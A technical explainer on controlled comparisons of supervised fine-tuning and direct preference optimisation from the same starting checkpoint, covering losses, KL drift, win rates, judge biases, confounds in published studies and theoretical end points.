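# Supervised fine-tuning versus preference optimisation on the same base model: what controlled comparisons have found

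## The two training methods and the measures used to compare them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation are two ways of training a language model further after it has learned to predict text. Both can use the same data, which consists of prompts with two answers each, with one marked as better by a person or another model. SFT raises the probability of the better answers and can ignore the worse ones. Preference optimisation uses the contrast between the two. This takes more work, because somebody has to obtain the worse answers and compare them with the better ones, and more computation, because training has to process both. The cleanest way to test whether using the contrast produces a better model is to start both methods from the same model and compare the results.

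### Models, answers and pairs

A pretrained model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. That text contains errors, bad advice and poor code as well as good material, and a model that only continues text will reproduce all of it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model's knowledge should include the misconception, but the model should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Further training narrows what the model produces, ideally without removing what it has learned.

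A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Both training runs in a comparison begin from the same checkpoint, called the starting checkpoint. It may be a raw pretrained model or one that developers have already tuned on instructions, and a result from one kind may not hold for the other.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. "Chosen" means only that a judge preferred that answer to the other, so both may be good or both may be poor. SFT on chosen answers trains the model to copy them even if they are poor, while preference optimisation treats each one only as the better of the two.

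A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, one at a time. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01. For answers of realistic length these products become very small, so researchers use natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (here about −4.6). The log-probability of an answer is never above zero. When it rises by 1, the answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely. Longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities because they add up more terms.

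### The SFT loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on an example, and training changes the parameters in small steps that lower it. Write T(answer) for the log-probability that the model in training assigns to an answer. For one preference pair, the loss for SFT on chosen answers is

SFT loss = −T(chosen)

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the SFT loss is the pretraining loss with the prompt masked, so that only the answer's tokens count. Software often divides the summed loss by the number of tokens, but this report uses the plain sum to keep the arithmetic below simple. The loss doesn't include the rejected answer or any earlier version of the model, so only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far SFT moves the model from its starting checkpoint. Rafailov and colleagues included this method in their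 experiments as Preferred-FT.

### RLHF and the DPO loss

The older way to use the contrast is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a model on good answers, then sample pairs of answers from it and ask people to pick the better one. They fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score, to those choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(score of A − score of B). Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and zero to one half. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty, beta × KL(trained model ‖ reference model). The reference model is frozen and is normally the fine-tuned model from the first step. KL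 divergence (defined in the section on drift below) measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, and beta sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can shift towards answers on which the reward model is no longer accurate, which is one source of over-optimisation, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known fact about the RLHF objective, which is that it has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(score / beta), and then rescales everything so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling factor is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But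 the formula also works backwards. Write R(answer) for the log-probability under the reference model, and D(answer) = T(answer) − R(answer) for the change since then. If the trained model is the best possible one for some set of scores, then each score must equal beta × D(answer) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so that awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that anyone can compute from four log-probabilities:

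DPO loss = −log σ( beta × ( D(chosen) − D(rejected) ) )

D(chosen) is the increase in the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, and D(rejected) is the same quantity for the rejected answer. D(chosen) minus D(rejected) is how much training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities. The margin is this difference multiplied by beta. The logistic function turns the margin into a predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is high when the probability is low.

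A lower beta therefore allows more movement, because the gap has to widen further to reach the same margin. A margin of 2 requires the gap to widen by 20 when beta is 0.1, but only by 4 when beta is 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries of Reddit posts.

When the preference pairs came from a public dataset and the model that wrote the answers was not available, Rafailov and colleagues first ran SFT on the chosen answers. They used the resulting model as both the reference model and the starting point for DPO, so a "DPO model" made this way has also had SFT on those answers.

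The equivalence with RLHF assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the judges' preferences and that training reaches the optimum. With a finite set of pairs, the two approaches can produce different models.

### What one training step does

The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which to change the parameters. Let ∇T(answer) stand for the change that raises an answer's log-probability fastest. A step of SFT moves the parameters along

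∇T(chosen)

and a step of DPO moves them along

beta × σ(−margin) × ( ∇T(chosen) − ∇T(rejected) )

SFT trains the model only to raise the probability of the chosen answer. The rejected answer's probability may still change, because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one and the two answers often share words, but the loss has no term for it. DPO trains the model to raise the probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected answer in the same step.

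The factor σ(−margin) weights each pair. It is large when the margin is negative, meaning that training has so far moved the pair the wrong way, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that every pair starts with a margin of zero and so a weight of one half. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs it still ranks wrongly relative to the reference model. A pair can count as wrongly ranked even if the chosen answer is far more probable than the rejected one, provided the reference model favoured the chosen answer by even more.

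The weight is necessary. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without it that simply raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and on Reddit posts the resulting model repeated the same word over and over. This may be because a log-probability has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing the loss indefinitely by making rejected answers less likely. SFT on chosen answers doesn't have this problem because its loss cannot go below zero.

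### One pair worked through

The table shows three ways training might change the log-probabilities of the two answers in a single pair, with beta at 0.1. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model and gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −42.

| State of the model | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | SFT loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
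| Start | −40 | −42 | 2 | 40 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −39 | −45 | 6 | 39 | 0.513 |
| Both fall | −44 | −50 | 6 | 44 | 0.513 |
| Both rise | −36 | −37 | 1 | 36 | 0.744 |

The model starts out with the chosen answer about seven times as likely as the rejected one, yet the DPO loss is 0.693 (ln 2), the same as for a coin flip. The loss depends only on how much this ratio has changed from the reference model's, and at the start of training it has not changed.

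When the chosen answer rises by 1 to −39 and the rejected one falls by 3 to −45, the gap widens by 4. The margin is then 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and the preference loss drops to 0.513. The weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to about 0.4, so the next step will be slightly smaller. The supervised fine-tuning loss would also fall, because the chosen answer has become more likely.

Now suppose the two answers move to −44 and −50 instead. The chosen answer has lost 4 and the rejected one has lost 8. The gap has again widened by 4, so the DPO loss is again 0.513. But the chosen answer is now about 55 times less likely than at the start, and the SFT loss on it has risen from 40 to 44. The DPO loss depends on how much the gap widens, not on the chosen answer's own probability. The probability lost by these two answers must go to other answers, which no judge has compared and which do not appear in the loss.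 Those answers might be better than either one in the pair, or much worse. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports that both probabilities often fall together in real training.

The last row shows the opposite case. SFT has made the chosen answer much more likely, but it has raised the likelihood of the rejected answer even more. This state is the best of the four by the SFT loss and the worst by the DPO loss. Neither loss can serve as a neutral score for comparing the two methods, because each method is good at lowering its own loss.

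### Drift and KL divergence

Drift, which is not part of either loss, is how far a trained model has moved from the reference model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

It is not symmetric. Suppose that only two answers are possible, that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and that the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

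KL(trained ‖ reference) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

KL(reference ‖ trained) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

The difference grows as the trained model's probability of giving the second answer falls. When the probabilities of the two answers are 0.99 and 0.01, KL(trained ‖ reference) is 0.64 and KL(reference ‖ trained) is 1.61. If the second probability reaches zero, the first divergence is only 0.69, while the second is infinite. This is because the first averages over the trained model's answers and so gives little weight to those it has stopped producing, whereas the second weights answers by how often the reference model produces them. A drift figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its direction. Rafailov and colleagues measured KL(trained ‖ reference), the direction also used in the RLHF penalty. Summing over every possible answer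 is infeasible, so they computed the divergence at each token and added up the values along each answer.

The same asymmetry separates the two training objectives. Lambert describes SFT as minimising a forward KL, from the data to the model, and reinforcement learning as minimising a reverse KL, from the model to an ideal distribution that the rewards define. The forward objective heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to any answer in the data, so the model tends to spread its probability across all of them. The reverse objective penalises it for producing answers that the ideal distribution makes unlikely, so it can do well by concentrating on a few good ones. Both objectives measure divergence from a training target, whereas drift is measured from the starting checkpoint, and a large drift does not show whether the model improved.

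### Win rates and judges

Most studies measure quality by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's output to a fixed alternative. A win rate of 50% means the judge prefers each equally often. The alternative might be a human-written summary, the chosen answer from a held-out preference pair, or another model's output. Win rates against different alternatives are not comparable.

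*Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate is the only kind of evaluation that preference data can support by itself. The main alternative, ranking accuracy, is the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Ranking accuracy can be high even when the model would almost never write the answers in those pairs. Win rate is measured on answers the model does write, weighted by how often it writes them. Average reward is equivalent to a form of win rate if the Bradley–Terry model holds, but real preferences may not follow that model.

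A win rate is only as reliable as its judge. Human judges are slow, expensive and often disagree. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries from their DPO model with summaries from an RLHF model, two people gave the same verdict 65% of the time, rising to 87% where one side was clearly worse. The language model GPT-4 agreed with people at about the same rates, which is the standard argument for using a model as the judge. But judges with similar agreement rates on single verdicts can still produce different win rates. In the DPO comparison, people gave the DPO summaries a win rate of 58%. GPT-4 put DPO behind, at 47%, when the instructions asked only which summary covered the important points better, and ahead, at 54%, when they also asked for concision.

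Model judges also have biases unrelated to quality. *DIAL* (2026) lists biases towards one position, wordier answers and the judge's own output, and notes that a verdict can change when the two answers swap places. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for model judges, the judges favoured the first answer in every language and on every criterion. Position bias is easier to handle than the others. Rafailov and colleagues randomised the order for each comparison, so neither method gained from it on average.

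Shuffling does not correct length bias, the tendency to favour longer answers regardless of quality. In *PRIMEAPE*, when human annotators called a tie and the model judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The size of the bias varies widely by judge. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less. If one training method lengthens a model's answers more than the other, length alone may account for part of any difference in win rate, and the size of that part depends on which people or model judged the answers.

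## How researchers keep the two methods comparable

Even a perfect judge cannot make a comparison fair if one method had more data, more training or more careful tuning than the other. SFT and preference optimisation need different inputs, so researchers cannot hold everything equal at once. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a study of SFT datasets, mostly left preference methods aside because each needs data in its own format, which makes "clean cross-method comparisons challenging". Researchers who do compare the two use five main designs, sometimes several in one study:

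- **Identical pairs:** both methods start from the same checkpoint and use the same preference pairs, but SFT gets only the chosen answers.
- **Equal budget:** both get the same number of labelled examples, or data that cost the same.
- **Added stage:** researchers run SFT first, add preference optimisation on top, and compare the model before and after.
- **Equal drift:** researchers compare models at the same KL divergence from the reference model.
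- **Equal length:** researchers compare answers of similar length, or correct the win rate for length.

### Identical pairs

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained two copies each of the 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct models, one with DPO on a set of preference pairs and the other with SFT on the chosen answers from the same pairs. Both copies had the same starting checkpoint and prompts, so these cannot explain any difference between them. This is the most direct test of what the rejected answers add once researchers have collected them.

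DPO still involves more training than SFT on the same data. With 10,000 pairs, DPO trains on 20,000 answers and SFT on 10,000. DPO also needs the reference model's log-probability for every answer. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calculated these once before training, which avoids keeping a second model in memory but still takes one forward pass per answer. As a rule of thumb, computing a gradient takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so training on an answer takes about as much as three forward passes. If all answers are equally long, one epoch takes SFT the equivalent of 10,000 × 3 = 30,000 forward passes and DPO 20,000 × 3 + 20,000 = 80,000, or about 2.7 times as much.

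Each way of closing this gap introduces another difference. A second pass of SFT brings the count to 20,000, but the model sees the same answers twice. Another 10,000 chosen answers would give SFT information that DPO never had. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), which compared versions of DPO with each other, matched the number of parameter updates (7,580 against 7,595) and the number of answers that contributed gradients. It left extra forward passes unmatched, although they made one version 1.24 times slower, on the grounds that computation can improve a model only by changing its parameters. By the same reasoning, researchers could leave DPO's passes through the reference model unmatched, but not its rejected answers, which do change the parameters.

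The way researchers build the pairs also affects what SFT copies. For an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations of each prompt and formed all six possible pairs. The best continuation is chosen in three pairs, the second best in two and the third best in one, so SFT on the chosen continuations from all six pairs also trains the model to copy the third best of four. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instead paired the same chosen answer with each of three rejected ones.

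Results also depend on how good the chosen answers are compared with what the starting checkpoint already produces. Geng and colleagues removed answers from models rated near or above the smaller Llama, so SFT trained the Llamas to copy weaker models. This made both Llamas worse, but it is little evidence of how SFT would perform with better answers.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, avoided most of these problems by using a much simpler task. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The correct label was the chosen answer and the wrong label was the rejected one. Because there are only two labels, knowing the right one is enough to identify the wrong one, so DPO gets no information that SFT lacks, which is rarely the case in real uses of preference data.

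### Equal budget

A developer who has money but no data yet must instead decide whether to spend it on good answers or on comparisons. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) fixed the total number of labelled examples, at values from 100 to 20,000, and divided it in five proportions, from all SFT examples to all preference pairs. They first counted one SFT example as equal to one pair, then varied the price of an SFT example from ten times that of a pair to a fifth of it. The best-known early experiment, on Reddit summaries in 2020, had no SFT baseline that used the same amount of human labour.

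Raghavendra and colleagues used different data for the two methods, with no prompt appearing in both sets. For school mathematics, GPT-4o wrote the SFT answers, while a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote the answers in the preference pairs and GPT-4o only scored them. SFT therefore used answers from a much stronger model than DPO did. Developers may well face that choice, but the results mix the effect of the training method with the effect of which model wrote the answers.

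The researchers also treat the cost of training as negligible. They report that training on 10,000 examples takes an hour of computing at $1.75, or about $0.0002 per example (the paper gives $0.00001, apparently a slip). That is tiny compared with the $0.50 to $1 they quote for a human-written answer, but it is about 16% of the $0.0011 they paid to have GPT-4o label a pair. The extra computing that DPO needs therefore starts to matter when the data is cheap and machine-made.

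### An added preference stage

*Value Drifts* (2025) describes preference optimisation after SFT as common practice, and many papers report scores before and after the second stage. This comparison shows whether the extra stage is worth having, but not that the contrast between preferred and rejected answers produced the gain, because the second model has also had more training and often new data.

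Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, illustrate both points. In their main experiments on following instructions, they used UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for the preference stage. This is fair for comparing preference methods with each other, which was their aim, but the gap between their SFT and DPO models includes whatever UltraFeedback added. In a separate experiment, they used UltraFeedback for both stages. That removes the difference in data, though the DPO model still trains for one more epoch (a full pass over the data) than the SFT model it starts from.

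The comparison also needs a third model as a control, which starts from the same SFT checkpoint and gets more SFT on the chosen answers. Rafailov and colleagues included this control in their experiment on Reddit summaries. They started DPO, PPO and SFT on chosen answers from the same GPT-J model, already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. With this control, researchers can compare SFT and preference optimisation using the same set of preference pairs.

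The length of the SFT stage can also confound the comparison. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained models to detect security flaws in code and found that more epochs of SFT consistently improved the later preference stage. A study that starts DPO from a lightly trained SFT model may therefore underestimate what both methods can achieve. Feng and Yang got better results when they started DPO after nine epochs of SFT than after three, but their four training strategies all finished within 0.6 percentage points of each other, with one run each, so chance could explain the order.

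### When SFT produces the reference model

The most common mistake in reading these studies is to overlook that a DPO model may already have had SFT on the chosen answers. Researchers who don't have a fine-tuned model make DPO's reference model this way.

The dialogue experiment of Rafailov and colleagues is an example. Their data were 170,000 conversations with an assistant, each ending in a preferred and a less preferred reply, and they started from Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model. The paper lists Preferred-FT and DPO as separate methods, but the two results come from consecutive points in one training process:

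Pythia-2.8B → SFT on chosen answers → DPO on the pairs

The comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO. A higher win rate for the second model shows that the DPO stage helped, but not that DPO would beat SFT if each started from Pythia-2.8B, or that DPO helped more than another round of SFT would have. Readers can easily miss this because the Reddit experiment in the same paper runs the two methods side by side.

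DPO works best when the reference model resembles the model that wrote the reply pairs, so researchers first run SFT on the preferred replies to bring it closer. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) still did this, giving each of its four starting models one epoch of SFT on the preferred replies before DPO.

Two controls would separate the effects of SFT and DPO. The first continues SFT from the Preferred-FT model for as long as DPO trains. The second runs DPO directly on the pretrained model, using that same model as the reference. Raghavendra and colleagues found that running DPO directly did poorly on mathematics. Comparing SFT alone with DPO alone may therefore not matter much to developers, so the first control is more useful.

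### Equal drift

A model may score higher simply because it moved further from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues checked for this in the film-review experiment, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They made 22 training runs across several methods, measured reward and drift from the reference model every 100 steps, and compared the methods' rewards at each level of drift.

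This design suits SFT less well because SFT has no setting like beta. For DPO, the researchers tried beta values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, which produce very different amounts of drift. For SFT on chosen answers, they varied only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples and probably changes drift much less. The SFT results therefore come mostly from snapshots of similar runs. Trying several learning rates would have covered a wider range of drift.

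Measured drift also depends on the choice of reference model. In the dialogue experiment, the SFT model is the reference, so its drift is zero by definition, however far SFT moved it from Pythia-2.8B. A fair comparison would measure both models' drift from Pythia-2.8B.

Two models with equal drift can also have changed in different ways. One might have become more accurate while the other learned to write more. Drift is summed over tokens, so a model that writes longer answers can accumulate more of it even if it has changed no more per token.

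### Equal length

Researchers can control for answer length by asking judges to reward concision, comparing only answers of similar length, or correcting win rates statistically. Gorbatovski and colleagues reported raw and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In one experiment, the raw win rate was 20.0% for DPO and 17.8% for ORPO, a preference method without a reference model. After the correction, it was 23.4% for DPO and 24.1% for ORPO. The correction reversed the order, though both gaps are too small to rank the methods with confidence.

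Some answers are longer because they contain something useful, and it is hard to correct for the judge's bias towards longer answers without also removing some of the credit for that content.

### The main studies by design

The table lists three experiments by Rafailov and colleagues separately because each has a different design.

| Study | Design | Starting checkpoint | What stays unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
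| Rafailov and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Identical pairs | GPT-J after SFT on human summaries | Answers seen, computing |
| Geng and colleagues | Identical pairs | Llama 3 Instruct, 3B and 8B | Answers seen, number of updates |
| Feng and Yang | Identical pairs, added stage | GPT-2 | Total epochs in the added-stage runs |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Equal budget | Pretrained Llama and Qwen models | Prompts, source of the answers |
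| Rafailov and colleagues, dialogue | Added stage | Pythia-2.8B | DPO model has SFT as well |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Added stage, with drift and length reported | Pretrained Llama and Mistral models | Total training, often the data |
| Li and colleagues | Added stage | SFT models with different numbers of epochs | Total training |
| Rafailov and colleagues, film reviews | Equal drift | GPT-2-large after SFT on reviews | Range of settings tried |

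### Tuning

The learning rate sets the size of each change to the parameters. Giving both methods the same rate and number of steps would almost certainly leave one of them with poor settings. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains this using an effective learning rate, which is how strongly training pushes on a given answer. In DPO, this rate varies with the pair's margin and is negative for rejected answers.

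Researchers use much lower learning rates for DPO than for SFT. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed the recommended range for each loss, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) used a rate 25 times lower for DPO than for SFT. The rates below are in millionths, so 5 means 0.000005.

| Study | SFT rate | DPO rate | Beta | Epochs (SFT / DPO) |
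|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | 1 to 50 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 5 or 10, length-normalised | 1 or 2 / 1 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 2 / 2 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, same data for both stages | 6 | 0.5 to 1 | Tuned | 1 / 1 |
| *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* | 5 | 1 | 5, length-normalised | 1 / 1 |
| *Olmo Hybrid* | 25 | 1 | 5, length-normalised | 2 / 1 |

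No fixed ratio between the two learning rates would work everywhere. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, gives a DPO rate of 1 millionth for a 7-billion-parameter model that answers directly and 0.08 millionths for one of the same size that reasons at length first. Both used the same loss, but their starting checkpoints and data differed. Rates also depend on which parameters training changes. Raghavendra and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, so their rates do not carry over to full fine-tuning.

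Beta values can also mislead, because their effect depends on how the loss is written. The length-normalised version of DPO divides each answer's change in log-probability by its number of tokens. For an answer of 100 tokens, a beta of 5 therefore has the same effect as 0.05 in the ordinary loss, which is half the usual 0.1. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched values from 0.01 to 0.3 for ordinary DPO and from 0.3 to 3 for its normalised version. Feng and Yang write their DPO loss without a reference model, so their beta of 0.2 doesn't keep the trained model close to a reference. Even within a study, one value may not suit every run. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used 0.05 for most models but had to raise it to 0.2 for one with 70 billion parameters, which had started to repeat itself or count upwards at the end of its answers.

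Matching the number of updates creates a similar problem. Geng and colleagues processed 256 answers per update for SFT and 32 pairs per update for DPO. At those sizes, 10,000 pairs give 39 updates of SFT and 313 of DPO. To match DPO's count, SFT would have to go through its data eight times, and by then the model might have memorised much of it.

A comparison is fairer when each method is tuned separately with similar effort. Geng and colleagues, for example, tried eight combinations of settings for DPO and six for SFT. If a study compares the best of 24 DPO runs with a single SFT run, some of DPO's lead may be luck, especially if the researchers chose the best run using the same test they report. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight preference methods with the same kind of search, the advantages over DPO that earlier papers had reported often disappeared.

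### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable one. At 1, it samples from its unadjusted probabilities, so unlikely tokens appear more often. Researchers choose the temperature after training.

Rafailov and colleagues tested sampling temperatures from 0 to 1 on summaries of Reddit posts. At temperature 0, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's did so 57% of the time. As the temperature rose, DPO's win rate fell much less than PPO's, which could drop to the level of the original GPT-J model. A comparison at high temperature alone would therefore have made DPO's lead over PPO look much larger.

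Sampling temperature can even reverse the ranking of the two methods. People preferred summaries from the SFT model at temperature 0.25 to those from PPO at temperature 0 only 43% of the time, so PPO was ahead. But they preferred summaries from PPO at temperature 1 to the same PPO temperature 0 summaries only 17% of the time. A study that compared SFT at 0.25 with PPO at 1 would therefore probably have ranked SFT higher. It is safer to test each method over a range of temperatures and choose the best one for each on prompts outside the final test.

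### Questions to ask of any comparison

- Which exact checkpoint did each run start from, and what training had it already had?
- Did the DPO model also have SFT on the chosen answers? If so, did another model get extra SFT instead of DPO?
- How many answers did each method train on, and who wrote them?
- Did the researchers tune each method separately, with a similar number of attempts?
- Do they report drift and answer length alongside the win rate, and from which model do they measure drift?
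- At what temperature did each model write its answers?
- How many training runs lie behind each number, and is the gap larger than the variation between runs?

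## What theory predicts when both methods see the same pairs

Theory can remove the differences in tuning, budget and luck that complicate real comparisons. Suppose that the model can represent any distribution over answers, that there are unlimited preference pairs, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Suppose also that the starting checkpoint, which is also the reference model, wrote both answers in every pair. Each method then has a definite end point, and its win rate and drift can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Real training breaks all of these conditions to some degree, which affects some predictions more than others.

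### The two end points

SFT reaches its lowest loss when the model produces each answer exactly as often as that answer appears among the chosen ones. To find out how often that is, write ref(answer) for the answer's probability under the reference model, and W(answer) for its chance of beating a random answer from that model. Each pair has two places to fill. An answer lands in a given place with probability ref(answer) and then wins with probability W(answer), so

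SFT end point = ref(answer) × 2 × W(answer)

Two random answers from the same model are equally likely to win, so W averages one half and these probabilities sum to one. The formula holds without assuming a reward or the Bradley–Terry model.

DPO's end point is the exact solution of the RLHF objective, from which Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss:

DPO end point = ref(answer) × exp(reward(answer) / beta) / Z

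Z is the factor that makes the probabilities sum to one. This formula does assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds.

Both methods reweight the reference model, but SFT can at most double an answer's probability because W cannot exceed 1. The difference matters most for good answers that the model rarely writes. Suppose one answer appears 1% of the time and beats any other answer 80% of the time, and the others are all equally good. SFT raises its share to 1.6%. DPO raises it to 3.9% at a beta of 1, and to more than 99.9% at a beta of 0.1.

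### Two answers worked through

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and A beats B 80% of the time. A random reference answer is A half the time, in which case A has a 50% chance of winning, and B the other half, so A's overall win rate is W(A) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. Similarly, W(B) = 0.35. After SFT, the model therefore gives A a probability of 2 × 0.5 × 0.65 = 65%.

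For DPO, an 80% preference for A over B means the reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. At a beta of 1, A ends up four times as likely as B, which gives A 80% of the probability shared between them. Halving beta squares that ratio to 16.

| Model | Share of A | Win rate over the reference | Drift (KL from the reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| SFT on chosen answers | 65% | 54.5% | 0.046 |
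| DPO, beta 2 | 66.7% | 55.0% | 0.057 |
| DPO, beta 1 | 80% | 59.0% | 0.193 |
| DPO, beta 0.5 | 94.1% | 63.2% | 0.469 |
| DPO, beta approaching 0 | 100% | 65.0% | 0.693 |

The win rate is the share of A times 0.65 plus the share of B times 0.35. It cannot exceed 65% because the reference model writes A half the time, and comparing A with A gives a tie.

The data fix a single end point for SFT, whereas DPO has a range of end points and beta determines which one it reaches. Along that range, each further point of win rate requires more drift than the last. The first 4.5 points took 0.046, and the last 1.8 points in the table took 0.224. At the bottom of the table the model never writes B, although one judgement in five favoured it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this outcome preference collapse. In theory, even a common beta of 0.1 comes close to it, making A about a million times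 as likely as B, but real training usually stops long before reaching that ratio.

The same arithmetic applies when SFT supplies DPO's reference model. Starting from 65% A, DPO at a beta of 1 ends at 88%. Its win rate over the original model is 61.4%, which is 2.4 points higher than with DPO alone at the same beta. The drift is only 0.14 from the SFT model but 0.33 from the original model.

### Gain at equal drift

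In the example with two answers, SFT and DPO at a beta of about 2.2 produce exactly the same model, so it is not evidence that DPO gains more from the same amount of drift.

With more than two answers, SFT and DPO could in principle produce different results. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath) compares their end points for three answers, where A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of about 44%, 33% and 22%. SFT moves these to 53%, 33% and 14%, while DPO at a beta of 0.1 puts more than 98% on A. DPO's large apparent advantage comes with much more drift from the reference model. When beta is raised to about 1.9, DPO drifts as far as SFT (0.026), and both have a win rate of 52.4%.

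Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out which model has the highest possible win rate for a given drift. That model weights each answer by exp(c × W(answer)), where c depends on the allowed drift. SFT's weight, 2 × W, is very close to exp(2W − 1) when W is near one half, so SFT already applies almost the ideal weights to most answers, which explains the near-tie.

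Gui and colleagues studied what happens when the judge always picks the better answer and the model has very many answers to choose from. SFT on chosen answers then has the same end point as best-of-two sampling, which draws two answers and keeps the better one. Both have a win rate of two thirds and a drift of 0.193. The ideal model with the same drift has a win rate less than one percentage point higher.

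Two thirds is also the most that SFT can reach with pairs from the reference model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that sampling n answers and keeping the best wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or two thirds when n is 2. The win rate is lower if judges sometimes pick the worse answer. Under ideal conditions, preference optimisation can gain almost nothing over SFT at the same drift, so the case for it is that it can go further than SFT.

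### Zhang and Ranganath's win-rate analysis

Zhang and Ranganath derived a general formula for how much SFT gains. If both answers in each pair come from the starting model, and training reaches SFT's end point, then

win rate over the starting model = 0.5 + 2 × variance of W

The variance is taken over the model's own answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. In the two-answer example, W is 0.65 or 0.35, so its variance is 0.0225 and the win rate is 54.5%, as in the table. If a model's answers to each prompt are all equally good, SFT on the chosen ones doesn't improve it, however many pairs we train on.

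Their second theorem covers any rule for deciding which answers to keep for SFT. The gain is the covariance between an answer's chance of being kept and its W, divided by the average chance of being kept. Keeping the winner of each pair keeps half of all answers. A stricter rule that still favours good answers makes the denominator smaller and the gain larger. With a perfect judge, SFT on the best of eight answers should win 89% of the time. Fresh data can also raise the limit on SFT's gain. If the SFT model in the two-answer example writes new pairs and trains on the winners, the probability of A rises from 65% to 79%.

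Zhang and Ranganath also separate methods that directly optimise win rate, such as RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model, from those that do not, which include SFT and DPO. They ask whether a method has two properties:

- **Correspondence:** every improvement in the objective improves the win rate.
- **Consistency:** the best possible value of the objective gives the highest possible win rate.

Methods that penalise drift can satisfy only weaker versions of correspondence and consistency. The weaker correspondence also counts lower drift as an improvement, and the weaker consistency requires the highest win rate for the allowed drift. RLHF satisfies both. DPO satisfies the weaker consistency, because it shares RLHF's end point, but not correspondence, and SFT satisfies neither.

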